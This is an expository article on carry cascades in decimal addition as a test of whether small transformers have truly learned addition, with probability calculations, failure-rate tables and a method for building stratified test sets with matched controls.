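# Long carry cascades as a test of whether transformers have learned addition

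## How carries work and what the models are asked to do

When people add two numbers on paper, they work one decimal place at a time, from the units upward, and carry a 1 whenever the digits in a place come to 10 or more. In 444 + 555 = 999, no place produces a carry. Increasing the first number by 1 gives 445 + 555 = 1000. The units now come to 10, their carry raises the tens from 9 to 10, the carry from the tens does the same to the hundreds, and every digit of the answer changes.

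Sums in which one carry has to travel through many places have become a test for transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models. A small transformer trained to get nearly all randomly drawn sums right may still fail on these. Addition is a good test because anyone can compute the right answer to any sum and work out beforehand which sums will be hard.

### Three kinds of column

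Call each decimal place of a sum a column, with the units as column 0. Let aᵢ and bᵢ be the two digits in column i, and cᵢ the carry that arrives there from below. Nothing arrives in the units, so c₀ = 0. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, write addition as a recursion, which for two numbers comes to:

- answer digit in column i = (aᵢ + bᵢ + cᵢ) mod 10
- carry to the next column, cᵢ₊₁ = ⌊(aᵢ + bᵢ + cᵢ) / 10⌋

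Here "mod 10" keeps the last digit and the brackets round down. The largest possible total in a column is 9 + 9 + 1 = 19, so the carry is always 0 or 1.

The sum of a column's two digits determines how it responds to an incoming carry. If the digits sum to 8 or less, the total is at most 9 even with an incoming carry, so the column never sends a carry to the next column. A column whose digits sum to 10 or more, called a carry-making column here, always sends one. If the digits sum to exactly 9, the total is 9 without an incoming carry and 10 with one, so this sum-9 column sends a carry only when it receives one.

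A carry cascade is a carry that starts in a carry-making column and passes through one or more sum-9 columns directly above it. Its depth is the number of consecutive sum-9 columns it passes through. The sum 445 + 555 has depth 2, and 77778 + 22222 = 100000 has depth 4. So does 54321 + 45679 = 100000, where the pattern is harder to spot. (Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, print that last total with one zero too many, and a few other long sums in this literature contain similar slips.)

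Whether a carry reaches a given column depends only on the deciding column, which is the nearest column to its right whose digits don't sum to 9. A carry arrives if the digits in the deciding column sum to 10 or more, and doesn't if they sum to 8 or less. In 3947 + 2058, the hundreds and tens both sum to 9, so the units column determines whether a carry reaches the thousands. The units sum to 15, so a carry arrives and the answer is 6005. In 3927 + 2058, the tens sum to 7, so the carry from the units stops there and the answer is 5985. If all the lower columns sum to 9, as in 444 + 555, there is no deciding column and no carry, because no carry enters the units column.

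*Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) gives a rule for working out carries by combining column labels. A column is labelled 1 if it certainly sends a carry, 0 if it certainly does not, and U, for uncertain, if its digits sum to 9. A units column that sums to 9 is labelled 0. Two neighbouring labels combine to the higher column's label, or to the lower column's if the higher one is U. The labels for 445 + 555 are U, U, 1, which combine to 1, and the labels for 444 + 555 are U, U, 0, which combine to 0.

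The order of the labels matters in this rule, but the grouping does not. A procedure can merge the top two columns before reading the units, or merge many pairs at once and then merge the results. Designers of fast electronic adders use the same property to avoid waiting for a carry to move up one column at a time. A procedure can therefore add correctly while working from the highest digit down. Quirke and colleagues programmed such an algorithm and ran a million additions without an error. The three cases above are a better guarantee, because a million sums are only one ten-thousandth of the 10 billion pairs of five-digit numbers.

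### Why the order of writing matters

Language models normally write an answer as people read it, highest digit first, whereas people adding by hand start from the units. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (Lee et al., 2023) states two lemmas about this difference. At each step, an algorithm that outputs the lowest digit first needs only the two digits in the current column and the carry from the previous one. An algorithm that outputs the highest digit first needs every digit of both numbers before it outputs anything.

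Having to output the highest digit first is a worst case, because that digit can depend on a carry from the lower columns. In 231 + 124 = 355, the tens sum to 5, which is enough to fix the hundreds digit. But in 256 + 142 = 398 and 246 + 155 = 401, both test items used by Baeumel and colleagues, the hundreds sum to 3 and the tens sum to 9. A procedure that considers only those two columns cannot tell the sums apart, even though one answer begins with 3 and the other with 4.

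The number of lower columns a model takes into account when it writes an answer digit is its lookahead. Suppose a rule works out each answer digit from the question alone, has a fixed lookahead, and assumes no carry when all the columns it can consult sum to 9. It would answer the opening pair of sums like this:

| Lookahead | 444 + 555 | 445 + 555 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 columns | 0999 | 0990 |
| 1 column | 0999 | 0900 |
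| 2 columns | 0999 | 0000 |
| 3 columns | 0999 | 1000 |

All four versions get 444 + 555 right, and only the last gets 445 + 555 right. A rule of this type with a lookahead of k columns handles a cascade if and only if its depth is less than k. Getting 77778 + 22222 right would take a lookahead of 5.

Lee and colleagues found that reversing the output makes addition easier to learn. They trained a transformer with about 10.6 million parameters on sums of two numbers of up to three digits. With ordinary output, its accuracy levelled off slightly above 85%, even with 10,000 training examples, while with reversed output it reached near-perfect addition at around 2,500. They also wrapped the reversed examples, but not the ordinary ones, in a marker symbol that they had found helpful, so the comparison did not isolate order completely. Still, the gap is large and in the direction that the lemmas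 suggest.

Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, got the opposite result when they trained a network of the same design and size on a million sums of four numbers, each drawn uniformly from 0 to 999. The version with ordinary output converged faster than the reversed one, and both learned the highest answer digit first and the units last. Their explanation is that the highest digit is easier to learn because, under uniform drawing, the leading digit of any one input gives some information about the leading digit of the answer, whereas no single input digit gives any information about the lower answer digits. When they replaced the thousands digit of the training answers with a random one, the reversed model failed to learn the lower digits at all, even though it wrote them first.

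The two experiments differ in the number of operands, the amount of data and how the researchers sampled it (Lee and colleagues balanced theirs by number length and number of carries), so it is hard to say which difference reversed the result. The lemmas hold either way, because they concern what information a correct procedure must use. Such a procedure may be easier or harder to learn by gradient training for separate reasons.

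### The parts of a transformer that matter here

A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, the units its designers split text into. In the small models each digit and each symbol is one token, so 54321 + 77779 = 132100 takes 18 tokens when written without spaces. The network holds a list of numbers for each position and updates these lists layer by layer. In each layer, attention heads copy information from earlier positions to later ones, which no other component can do. A small feed-forward network, usually called an MLP, then processes the information gathered at each position. After the last layer, the model outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The chosen token joins the sequence, and the process repeats for the next token.

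This layout makes the first answer digit hard to produce. The model reads both numbers from the highest digit down, so it sees the complete units column only when the last digit of the second number arrives. At the next position, the equals sign, it must produce the first digit of the answer. In 445 + 555, that digit depends on a carry from the units column, the last column to become available. A model with one or two layers cannot use the school method by moving the carry up one column per layer, because it would run out of layers after a column or two. It needs a shortcut, such as combining labels while the question is still coming in. Only tests of the trained model can establish whether it has learned a complete shortcut or uses a short lookahead.

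Training shows the model correct sums and adjusts its weights to reduce the next-token loss. For each answer digit, this loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct digit. The loss is about 0.01 when that probability is 0.99 and about 0.69 when it is 0.5. Training lowers the average loss over all the training sums, so a very rare type of sum has little effect on the average, even if the model does badly on it. In standard training, the model also receives the correct earlier digits when it predicts a later one. At test time it receives its own earlier digits instead, and it cannot go back and change a wrong first digit.

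### What the usual score measures

Most of the experiments report exact-match accuracy, the share of sums in which every answer digit is right. In the table above, the rule with a lookahead of two columns gets three of the four digits of 1000 right, but its answer is off by a thousand and counts as a failure under exact match.

How strict the test is, however, depends on which sums it includes. Researchers usually sample uniformly, drawing every digit of both numbers independently, with all ten digits equally likely. Every pair of numbers then has the same chance of appearing, so a type of sum that few pairs belong to is rarely tested, even if it is important. For three-digit addition, only about one pair in 10,000 consists of two single-digit numbers. Deep carry cascades are rare for a similar reason, and they become rarer with each added column. Not all researchers sample exactly this way.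 Baeumel and colleagues, for instance, drew numbers between 100 and 899.

A high score on new random sums can rule out memorisation without showing that a model has a procedure that works for every sum. Quirke and Barez trained a model for five-digit addition on about 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible questions, less than 0.02%. Its loss on other questions was low, and they reasonably conclude that it had not simply memorised the answers. But a rule with a short lookahead also generalises to new sums, and it scores well as long as the test contains few cascades deeper than the rule can handle.

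### Complete at one length, or correct at any length

"Works for every sum" can mean two things. A model is complete for a fixed number of digits if it answers every pair of numbers of that length correctly. A model could meet this finite requirement for five-digit numbers with a separate mechanism for each column. Length generalization is the ability to add numbers longer than any in training. The school method has both properties because it applies one rule to every column, regardless of how many there are, but a trained network can have either property without the other.

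Lee and colleagues report that their small transformers added accurately at the lengths they had trained on and poorly beyond them. When a single length was left out of the middle of the training range, the model struggled with that length too. They read this as a sign that the models learn a mapping tied to particular lengths rather than a flexible algorithm. That seems right, but such a model could still get every sum right at the lengths it trained on. Quirke and colleagues train a separate model for each length they study, from 5 to 15 digits, so the relevant question is whether each model handles every sum of its own length.

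Before the transformer experiments, *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (Price, Zaremba and Sutskever, 2016) tested addition on the Neural GPU, a different network that applies the same small set of operations repeatedly along the whole input. The trained models correctly added more than 99% of uniformly random test cases much longer than those in training, even though one wrong digit in a 100-digit number counted as a failure. With decimal numbers, however, most of these models became unreliable once a carry had to travel more than about six digits. Their success on longer random numbers was therefore not evidence that they could handle a long carry.

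## How rarely random sums contain long carry cascades

If digits are sampled uniformly, each column holds one of 100 equally likely digit pairs. Ten of these pairs sum to 9 (0 + 9, 1 + 8 and so on up to 9 + 0). Of the other 90, half sum to 10 or more and half sum to 8 or less, because replacing each digit with 9 minus itself turns a pair that sums to s into one that sums to 18 − s. A column therefore produces a carry on its own with probability 0.45, sums to 9 with probability 0.10, and does neither with probability 0.45.

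Digits in different columns are independent, so the probabilities multiply. A cascade of depth at least d starts at a given column if that column is carry-making and the d columns above it all sum to 9. The probability of this, called q below, is

q = 0.45 × 0.1^d

The probability is 4.5% for depth 1 and 45 in a million for depth 4, because each extra column makes the cascade ten times rarer.

Carries are common in random sums, but very few travel far. The chance that a column well above the units receives a carry is 0.45 + 0.045 + 0.0045 and so on, or almost exactly one half. Of those carries, 90% come straight from the next column down, 9% have passed through one column whose digits sum to 9, and only 1% have passed through two or more such columns.

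The number of carries in a sum does not determine its depth either. In 4848 + 5355 = 10203, all four columns send a carry, but the hundreds column would have sent one even without receiving one, so the sum contains two cascades of depth 1 and none of depth 3. Izsak and Pippenger make the same point with the binary sum 0101 + 1111 in *Carry Propagation in Multiplication by Constants* (2008). This matters because Lee and colleagues balanced their training data by number of carries, and a sum can have many carries but no cascade.

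Long carries are much more common in binary. Of the four possible digit pairs in a column, 1 + 1 makes a carry, 0 + 1 and 1 + 0 pass one on, and 0 + 0 stops it, so a cascade of depth at least d starts at a given column with probability 1/4 × (1/2)^d. Price and colleagues use the simpler figure 2^−k for a bit that is carried k times, which differs only by a constant factor. They conclude that random examples will not expose a failure to carry further than about 20 bits, and 2^−20 is about one in a million. For decimal numbers, they give the chance of carrying k digits as 10^k, evidently meaning 10^−k. This chance falls to one in a million at six digits, about the distance at which most of their decimal models became unreliable.

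### The longest carry in a random sum

Computer designers worked on this problem long before anyone trained a network to add. In their 1946 plan for an electronic computer, Burks, Goldstine and von Neumann (1946), in *Preliminary discussion of the logical design of an electronic computing instrument*, considered a machine that adds all 40 pairs of binary digits at once and then performs the carries one after another. In the worst case there are 39 carries to perform in sequence. The designers thought it wasteful to allow 39 times as long for the carries as for the digits, so they asked how long the longest carry is on average. They proved that for two random n-bit numbers it is at most log₂ n. For 40 bits the bound is about 5.3 and the actual average 4.62. (They count the column that makes the carry, so their length is the depth plus one.)

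Their proof rests on a recursion that works equally well for decimal sums. Let f(n) be the probability that a sum of two n-digit numbers contains a cascade of depth d or more. There are two ways for this to happen. Either the lowest n − 1 columns already contain such a cascade, or they do not and the top column completes one. In the second case the top d + 1 columns must consist of a carry-making column with d sum-9 columns above it, and the n − d − 1 columns below must contain no such cascade. In decimal this gives

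f(n) = f(n − 1) + q × [1 − f(n − d − 1)]

where f(n) = 0 if n is d or less, because the cascade would not fit.

Later work gave more precise estimates of the average. According to Izsak and Pippenger, Claus showed that it is at least log₂ n − 2, and the computer scientist Donald Knuth found that it is very close to log₂ n − 0.67, apart from an error that shrinks as n grows and a periodic variation of less than two millionths. Knuth also showed that the longest carry has length k or more with probability close to 1 − e^(−n/2^(k+1)). Izsak and Pippenger explain that such a carry could start in about n places, each with probability 1/2^(k+1), and that these rare events occur roughly as if they were independent. Pippenger (2001), in *Analysis of Carry Propagation in Addition*, derived Knuth's result by elementary methods and added an exact formula and the variance. The variance stays near 3.5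 for long numbers, so the longest carry is usually within a few bits of its average.

*On the Number of Iterations Required by von Neumann Addition* (Grübel and Reimers, 2001) studies an addition procedure that works in rounds, for any number base b. The first round adds the digits in each column, keeps the last digit of each total, and writes any carries in a separate row, shifted one place to the left. Each later round adds the carries to the result in the same way, and the procedure stops when no carries remain. For 445 + 555, the successive results are 0990, 0900, 0000 and 1000.

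The rules with lookahead 0, 1, 2 and 3 gave these same answers to this sum in the earlier table. In general, a rule that looks ahead k columns and assumes no carry when those columns do not determine it gives the same answer as this procedure stopped after k + 1 rounds. The classical results on the number of rounds therefore also show how much lookahead random sums require. Knuth's formula for base b, as quoted by Grübel and Reimers, gives an average of about log₁₀ n + 1.4 rounds for n-digit decimal numbers. A cascade of depth d needs d + 2 rounds, so the deepest cascade in a random sum has an average depth of about 0.4 columns for 10-digit numbers and 1.4 for 100-digit numbers, increasing by about one column each time the numbers become ten times longer.

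*Addition in log2 n + O(1) Steps on Average*, by Beigel, Gasarch and colleagues, describes the binary version of the procedure, which loops until no carry is left. Because long carries are rare, adding two n-bit numbers takes about log₂ n steps on average, though it takes about n in the worst case. A long carry makes the procedure slower, but the answer is still correct. A transformer cannot run for longer on a harder sum, so if it has learned only the first few rounds, a long carry makes its answer wrong.

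### How an incomplete rule scores

A rule with a lookahead of d columns can assume no carry when those columns don't determine whether there is one. This rule fails on exactly the sums that contain a cascade of depth d or more, so its failure rate under uniform sampling is f(n).

The case of five-digit numbers and d = 1 can be worked out by hand. A cascade of depth 1 or more needs a carry-making column with a sum-9 column directly above it. There are four places for such a pair of columns: columns 0 and 1, 1 and 2, 2 and 3, or 3 and 4. Each place has probability 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.045, and the four together give 0.18. That figure counts some sums twice, namely those with such a pair in two places. Two overlapping places can't both hold one, because the shared column would have to sum to 9 and to 10 or more at once. That leaves three combinations (0–1 with 2–3, 0–1 with 3–4, and 1–2 with 3–4),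 each with probability 0.045² = 0.002025. Five columns have no room for three pairs, so the failure rate is

0.18 − 3 × 0.002025 = 0.173925, or about 17.4%

The recursion gives the same result. Starting from one column, f takes the values 0, 0.045, 0.09, 0.132975 and 0.173925.

Izsak and Pippenger write this kind of count as a general formula for binary numbers. With the decimal probabilities put in, it becomes

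f(n) = C(n − d, 1) q − C(n − 2d, 2) q² + C(n − 3d, 3) q³ − …

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j things from m, and the series stops when no more cascades fit. For 10-digit numbers and d = 1, the terms are 0.4050 − 0.0567 + 0.0032 − 0.0001, which comes to 0.3514.

The failure rates below are direct calculations from these formulas, not measurements or figures from the papers.

| Shallowest cascade that the rule gets wrong | 5-digit sums | 10-digit sums | 15-digit sums |
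|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 1 | 17.4% | 35.1% | 49.1% |
| Depth 2 | 1.35% | 3.57% | 5.74% |
| Depth 3 | 0.090% | 0.315% | 0.539% |
| Depth 4 | 0.0045% | 0.027% | 0.0495% |
| Depth 5 | cannot occur | 0.00225% | 0.0045% |
| Depth 6 | cannot occur | 0.00018% | 0.00041% |

On five-digit sums, a lookahead of two columns is enough for 98.65% accuracy, three for 99.91%, four for 99.9955%, and five for 100%. A one-layer model that Quirke and Barez analysed scored close to the two-column figure. A rise from 98.65% to 99.91% could mean that a model has gained one more column of lookahead and still has no complete procedure, although researchers might just as well interpret the difference as the last traces of incomplete training.

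The same rule fails more often on longer numbers because a cascade can start in more places, but the effect is modest. On 100-digit numbers, a rule that fails at depth 4 or more still gets 99.57% of random sums right. A rule that looks only four columns down can therefore meet Price and colleagues' criterion for successful generalization, a score above 99% on numbers of this length.

The failure rate also depends slightly on a rule's default when the columns it checks don't determine the carry. If a rule with a lookahead of two columns defaults to a carry, instead of no carry, when both columns sum to 9, its failure rate on five-digit sums is 1.45% instead of 1.35%. The increase comes from sums whose three lowest columns all sum to 9, where there is no deciding column and no carry. But the two versions of the rule fail on entirely different sums. The version that defaults to a carry gets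 445 + 555 right but answers 1999 to 444 + 555. It would pass a test made up only of carry cascades, so a thorough test also needs long runs of columns that sum to 9 and receive no carry.

### Unequal lengths, other ranges and more than two numbers

Experiments often add numbers of different lengths, and this changes the figures less than one might expect. Where the longer number extends past the shorter one, each column is a single digit plus 0. Such a column cannot start a carry, but it still sums to 9 with probability 0.1, when its digit is 9. A cascade can therefore start only where the two numbers overlap, but it can continue into the rest of the longer number, as in 99995 + 7 = 100002.

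Cascades of depth 6 or more are exactly as frequent when a 10-digit number is added to a 5-digit one as when both numbers have 10 digits, at 1.8 per million sums. Such cascades have to start in one of the four lowest columns, and the shorter number covers all of those. Drawing both lengths at random makes deep cascades rarer, because many of the sums are then too short to contain one. If each length is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 10 digits, the rate for depth 6 or more falls from 1.8 to about 0.7 per million, and the rate for depth 2 or more falls from 3.57% to about 1.6%. The same incomplete rule therefore scores higher on a mixed-length test than on a test at the maximum length.

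The range of the numbers also matters slightly. If both numbers have the same length and neither starts with a zero, the chance of a sum-9 column in the top place falls from 10% to 8 in 81, or 9.9%. Baeumel and colleagues used numbers from 100 to 899, whose hundreds digits run from 1 to 8. Of the 64 possible pairs of those digits, 8 sum to 9, so the chance rises to 12.5%.

When m numbers are added, the carry into a column can be anything from 0 to m − 1, so the three kinds of column no longer cover every case when m is greater than 2. A useful measure is how often the k columns below a given column do not determine its incoming carry.

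When k = 1, the unknown carry into the column below can be as large as m − 1. It can affect the outgoing carry only if the last digit of that column's digit sum is at least 11 − m. That last digit is uniformly distributed, so the probability is (m − 1)/10 for up to ten numbers. In that case the outgoing carry is one of two consecutive values, and each further column preserves this uncertainty with probability exactly 0.1, as with two numbers.

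| Columns the rule can consult | Two numbers | Three numbers | Four numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% undecided | 20% | 30% |
| 2 | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

Undecided carries are thus three times as common in sums of four numbers, like those in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, as in sums of two. They still become ten times rarer with each additional column, so a short lookahead works almost as well.

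Izsak and Pippenger prove a related result for binary hardware. A circuit that adds several numbers can first reduce them to two by "carry-save" steps, in which every carry moves only one place, and then add those two in the ordinary way. When the original numbers are shifted copies of one random number, as in multiplication by a constant, the longest carry in the final addition has the same distribution as for two independent random numbers, up to terms that vanish as the numbers grow. Long carries therefore remain rare even though the two final numbers are far from independent.

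### What a clean test can exclude

A model that makes no errors in a test of a million sums may still have a true failure rate above zero. A Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions, gives an upper limit on that rate. The limit is the failure rate p at which the model would have only a 2.5% chance of making no errors, so (1 − p)^1,000,000 = 0.025, and p is 3.69 per million. Quirke and colleagues report this limit for the nine of their 16 addition-only models that made no errors in a million questions.

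The limit applies to the average failure rate over the distribution the test sums came from. If that distribution was uniform, the limit is weak evidence about any type of sum that is rarer than the limit itself. In 10-digit sums, cascades of depth 6 or more occur 1.8 times per million. A model that failed on exactly these sums would have a failure rate of 1.8 per million, well inside the interval from 0 to 3.69. It would also have about a 17% chance of showing no failures in a million sums, because the probability that the test contains no such cascades is e^−1.8.

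The next table gives the same calculation for other depths in 10-digit sums.

| Depth of cascade | Expected number in a million sums | Chance that a million sums contain none | Sums needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 270 | practically zero | 11,000 |
| 5 or more | 22.5 | practically zero | 133,000 |
| 6 or more | 1.8 | 17% | 1.7 million |
| 7 or more | 0.135 | 87% | 22 million |
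| 8 or more | 0.009 | 99.1% | 330 million |
| 9 | 0.00045 | 99.96% | 6.7 billion |

A test of a million random sums with no errors rules out any rule that always fails on cascades of depth 5 or more, since such a rule would almost certainly have made errors. The test is much weaker evidence against a model that fails only sometimes. A model that got one in ten of these cascades wrong would average 2.25 errors per million sums, and would still make no errors about 11% of the time.

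The rarity of the deepest possible cascade depends heavily on the number of digits. In a five-digit sum, the deepest cascade has depth 4, and a million uniform sums contain about 45 of them. A perfect score on a test of that size therefore rules out total failure on even this hardest type of sum, and limits the failure rate on it to about 8% (3.69 divided by 45). A test of only 10,000 sums has an expected 0.45 depth-4 cascades and a 64% chance of containing none, so the significance of a perfect score on five-digit addition depends on the size of the test.

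Accuracy standards that allow a few errors make failures on long cascades even easier to miss. Quirke and colleagues credit a model with 99.999% accuracy if it gets fewer than 10 questions in a million wrong. On uniformly drawn questions, a rule that looks ahead only six columns would average 1.8 errors per million at 10 digits and about 4 at 15 digits, so it would nearly always meet that standard. The score alone therefore could not distinguish such a rule from correct addition, though this is no evidence that their models use one.

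Readers can also easily overestimate how often the hardest sums occur. Quirke and colleagues put the frequency of the "deepest-cascade class" in 10-digit addition at about 3 in 10,000. That is consistent with the frequency of cascades of depth 4 or more, which is 2.7 in 10,000. Cascades of depth 9, the deepest possible with ten columns, are 600,000 times rarer than those of depth 4 or more. Still, 45 billion pairs of 10-digit numbers produce one, and anyone can construct such a pair without searching by choosing two units digits that sum to 10 or more and making the digits in each remaining column sum to 9.

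## Tests built around long carries

Researchers can write sums with long carries themselves instead of waiting for random sampling to produce them. Price and colleagues did this to test how far the Neural GPU, a recurrent convolutional network, could carry. The network takes more steps on longer inputs, enough to move a carry along a whole number, so a failure on long carries means that it has not learned to use those steps.

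Researchers trained 1,121 decimal addition models that differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training data. For each model, they measured how many digits a carry could travel before the error rate passed 50%. This threshold was between 7 and 9 digits for 94% of the models and at least 33 for about 5.5%, with almost none in between. The best model reached 112 digits.

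A test on random 100-digit sums could hardly have separated the two groups, because a model that failed every cascade of depth 7 or more would still score 99.9996%.

The gap between 9 and 33 suggests that the better models had found a different solution, not just a slightly longer version of the usual one. Even so, their thresholds thinned out quickly: about 1% of all models reached 52 digits. Price and colleagues estimate that finding a model that carries 1,000 digits would take some 200 million seeds. (A power law through the percentages they quote gives a few million, which is hardly more practical.)

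Adding long carries to the training data did not remove the limit either. The training numbers had 20 digits, so no carry could travel further than that. The trained models usually handled a carry of length 20 but not one of length 30. A test of long carries should therefore state the length of the numbers as well as the length of the carry.

### How to build the test

To produce a sum of two n-digit numbers with a cascade of depth d:

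1. Choose the column s where the carry starts. It can be any column from 0 to n − d − 1, so that the cascade fits.
2. Fill column s with one of the 45 digit pairs that sum to 10 or more.
3. Fill each of the next d columns with one of the 10 pairs that sum to 9, drawing separately for each column.
4. If there is a column directly above these, give it one of the 90 pairs that do not sum to 9. Otherwise the cascade would be deeper than intended.
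5. Fill the remaining columns at random, and discard the sum if they happen to contain another cascade of depth d or more.

With n = 8, d = 3 and s = 2, this might give 53084726 + 12915641 = 66000367. The hundreds digits sum to 13, and the next three columns to the left (4 + 5, 8 + 1 and 0 + 9) each sum to 9 before the carry.

Drawing each sum-9 column separately matters because a model could learn to recognise a row of identical digits. A test made up of sums like 99999 + 1 would not show whether the model can handle 54321 + 45679. But random draws at depth 9 will almost never produce a row of nine 9s, so it makes sense to add a few such sums by hand.

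Tests on short numbers may not need sampling. Only 450,000 pairs of five-digit numbers contain a cascade of depth 4, so a small model can be tested on all of them.

Each cascade also needs a matched control with the same run of nines but no carry. A simple way to make one is to lower the total of the starting column by 10. Replacing 7 + 6 with 2 + 1 in the example gives 53084226 + 12915141 = 65999367. The two answers differ by 1000, the value of the carry.

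A fixed rule that ignores column s must write the same digit above the run of nines in both sums. The correct digits there differ, so the rule can get at most one sum of each pair right. It is therefore useful to count a pair as correct only if the model answers both sums correctly. A rule that always assumes a carry, or never does, then scores 0% on cascades beyond its lookahead, and one that guesses separately for each sum averages 25%. The test should also include sums like 444 + 555, in which the nines run down to the units column.

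An experiment in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers* (Kruthoff, 2024) shows that a test without controls can mislead. Kruthoff trained two-layer transformers that added three-digit numbers perfectly, then removed an attention head that helped determine whether a carry arrives. The damaged models still got every digit right on sums that needed a carry into both the tens and the hundreds. On sums with no carries, they got the tens digit right only 31% of the time and the hundreds digit 52%, and the wrong digits were one too high. A test with only double-carry sums would have missed these errors.

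The starting column needs to vary because a model may have separate mechanisms for different columns. Suppose a model for 10-digit sums fails on cascades of depth 6 only when they start in the units column. At that depth, it would score 75% on a test that covers all four possible starting columns equally, but 0% on a test that always starts in the units column. Cascades that run through the top column are also worth testing because they add an extra digit to the answer.

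The model should give its most probable digit at each step. Picking digits at random according to their probabilities would add errors unrelated to carries.

### What 1,000 sums per depth can establish

If a model answers 1,000 cascades of one depth without an error, the Clopper–Pearson interval for its failure rate at that depth is 0 to 0.37%. A tester would need about 560 million uniformly drawn 10-digit sums to collect 1,000 cascades of depth 6 or more, and about 2.2 trillion to collect 1,000 of depth 9.

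On a test of 1,000 problems, a model that fails 1% of the time has only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of making no errors. A model that fails 0.1% of the time has a 37% chance. If a model makes 10 errors, the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%, and if it makes 500, from about 47% to 53%. That is precise enough to show the carry depth at which accuracy collapses, but not to compare two models that are both close to perfect.

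Splitting the sample by starting column weakens the conclusion for each column. With four starting columns and 250 sums for each, finding no errors at one column only limits the failure rate there to 1.5%. A model could also fail on an unusual arrangement of digits that the sample did not include.

Accuracy at each depth is more useful than a single average. Suppose a model answers every 10-digit sum correctly up to depth 3 and fails on everything deeper. It scores 33% on a test with equal numbers of sums at depths 1 to 9, but 99.97% on uniformly drawn sums. Readers can't interpret either score without knowing the mix of depths in the test. With accuracy by depth, they can also calculate the uniform score by weighting each depth by its frequency in uniformly drawn sums.

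### Why the number of carries is the wrong measure

The sum 4848 + 5355 has many carries but no deep cascade. Neither the number of carries nor the longest run of consecutive carries shows how far a single carry has to travel.

| Sum | Carries | Longest run of carries | Cascade depth | Lookahead needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 999 + 999 = 1998 | 3 | 3 | none | 1 |
| 4848 + 5355 = 10203 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
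| 445 + 555 = 1000 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

A cascade of depth d always produces at least d + 1 consecutive carries, but a long run of carries need not contain a cascade. In 999 + 999, for example, the digits in every column sum to 18, so each column produces a carry on its own. A rule can therefore predict the carry into a column by looking only at the column to its right.

Under uniform sampling, a long run of carries usually contains at most a shallow cascade. A column that receives a carry sends one with probability 0.45 + 0.10 = 0.55, so the chance of at least six consecutive carries starting in the units column is 0.45 × 0.55^5, or about 2.3%. A cascade of depth 5 or more starting there is about 5,000 times less likely. Random tests therefore contain many long runs of carries that a short lookahead can handle.

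This affects how to interpret a test by Zhao and colleagues. They trained separate models to add two, three and four numbers from 0 to 999, with the answers written units first. In "hard carry", one of their three special test sets, every column produces the largest possible carry, which is 1 when adding two numbers and 3 when adding four.

| Test set | Two numbers | Three numbers | Four numbers |
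|---|---|---|---|
| Hard carry | 99.99% | 99.48% | 95.17% |
| Numbers with the same hundreds and tens digits | 99.98% | 99.15% | 97.07% |
| Answer within 2 of a multiple of 1000 | 98.03% | 97.22% | 95.25% |

The two-number example of a hard carry is 999 + 999, which contains no cascade. Whether the set contains harder sums depends on how its definition uses "carry". If every column has to make its own carry, the two-number set contains no cascades, and the 99.99% does not measure performance on them.

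If an incoming carry can count toward producing the next one, the tens or hundreds digits can sum to 9. Drawing uniformly from all qualifying pairs of three-digit numbers would then give no cascade in 69% of cases and a cascade of depth 2 in just under 3%. A rule that failed at depth 2 would score about 97%, so on this reading the result would be evidence against such a rule.

On the same reading, the set's name fits better as more numbers are added. Of the qualifying digit combinations in the tens column, 18% need a carry from the units to reach the maximum carry when adding two numbers, 45% when adding three and 71% when adding four. From two numbers to four, accuracy falls by 4.8 points on this set, compared with 2.9 and 2.8 on the other two. The larger drop is consistent with trouble passing carries along, though adding more numbers also makes the task harder in other ways.

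The answers near a multiple of 1000 make a better cascade test. Among all pairs of numbers from 0 to 999 that add up to between 998 and 1002, 48% contain a cascade of depth 2. In another 38%, the tens and hundreds both sum to 9 and no carry reaches them, so the set even supplies something close to matched controls. (Price and colleagues used a similar idea for multiplication, where they chose numbers whose product was a power of the base or one less.)

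The two-number model did worst on this set, but its score of 98.03% suggests that it handles most depth-2 cascades correctly. A rule that failed on every such cascade would score only about 52% on those pairs.

However, the model had an easier task than one that writes the highest digit first, because it wrote the units first. In a column whose digits sum to 9, it writes 0 if a carry came in and 9 if not, so for the next column it can use that digit instead of checking the lower columns. Zhao and colleagues also sampled the digits with some randomness by default, so a few of the errors may be due to chance in the sampling.

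### Carry counts on 20-digit sums

Jelassi, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers*, trained transformers to add numbers of up to five digits and tested them on numbers of up to 20 digits. These models produce all the answer digits at once, so they cannot use lower answer digits to track a carry. One model got 57% of 20-digit sums right. The researchers sorted its results by number of carries and by longest run of consecutive carries. Almost all its failures were on sums with at least three carries, at least two of them consecutive. Having more carries or longer runs than that made no further difference.

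Most failures would fit this description even if they had nothing to do with carries, because direct calculation shows that 99.9% of random 20-digit sums have at least three carries and 98.5% have at least two in a row. Jelassi and colleagues also plot accuracy at each count, which in principle corrects for how common each count is. But a random test of 10,000 sums, their default size, contains only about seven with fewer than three carries. The comparison for consecutive carries is more reliable, since about 145 sums in such a test have no two carries in a row.

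Even that comparison does not show whether the model can pass a carry through a sum-9 column, because the second of two consecutive carries may come from a column whose digits already sum to 10 or more. Grouping the results by cascade depth would separate the two cases, and the random sums included enough cascades to do this. About 60% of random 20-digit sums contain a cascade of depth 1 or more, and 7.9% contain one of depth 2 or more.

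The wrong answers usually had only a few wrong digits, mostly in the two highest places. A short lookahead that worked the same way in every column would produce errors throughout the number, so cascade depth was probably not the only cause. Extrapolation from five digits to 20 is another obvious candidate.

*nanoGPT Arithmetic Explorer*, a MATLAB script that trains a small transformer to add, reports accuracy by the length of the longest carry chain. Its curves show that the model learns single carries first, then chains of two, and so on up to the longest chain in the training range. This breakdown is much closer to a stratified test than a single accuracy score is. However, a chain appears to mean a run of consecutive carries, which would put 999 + 999 and 445 + 555 in the same group.

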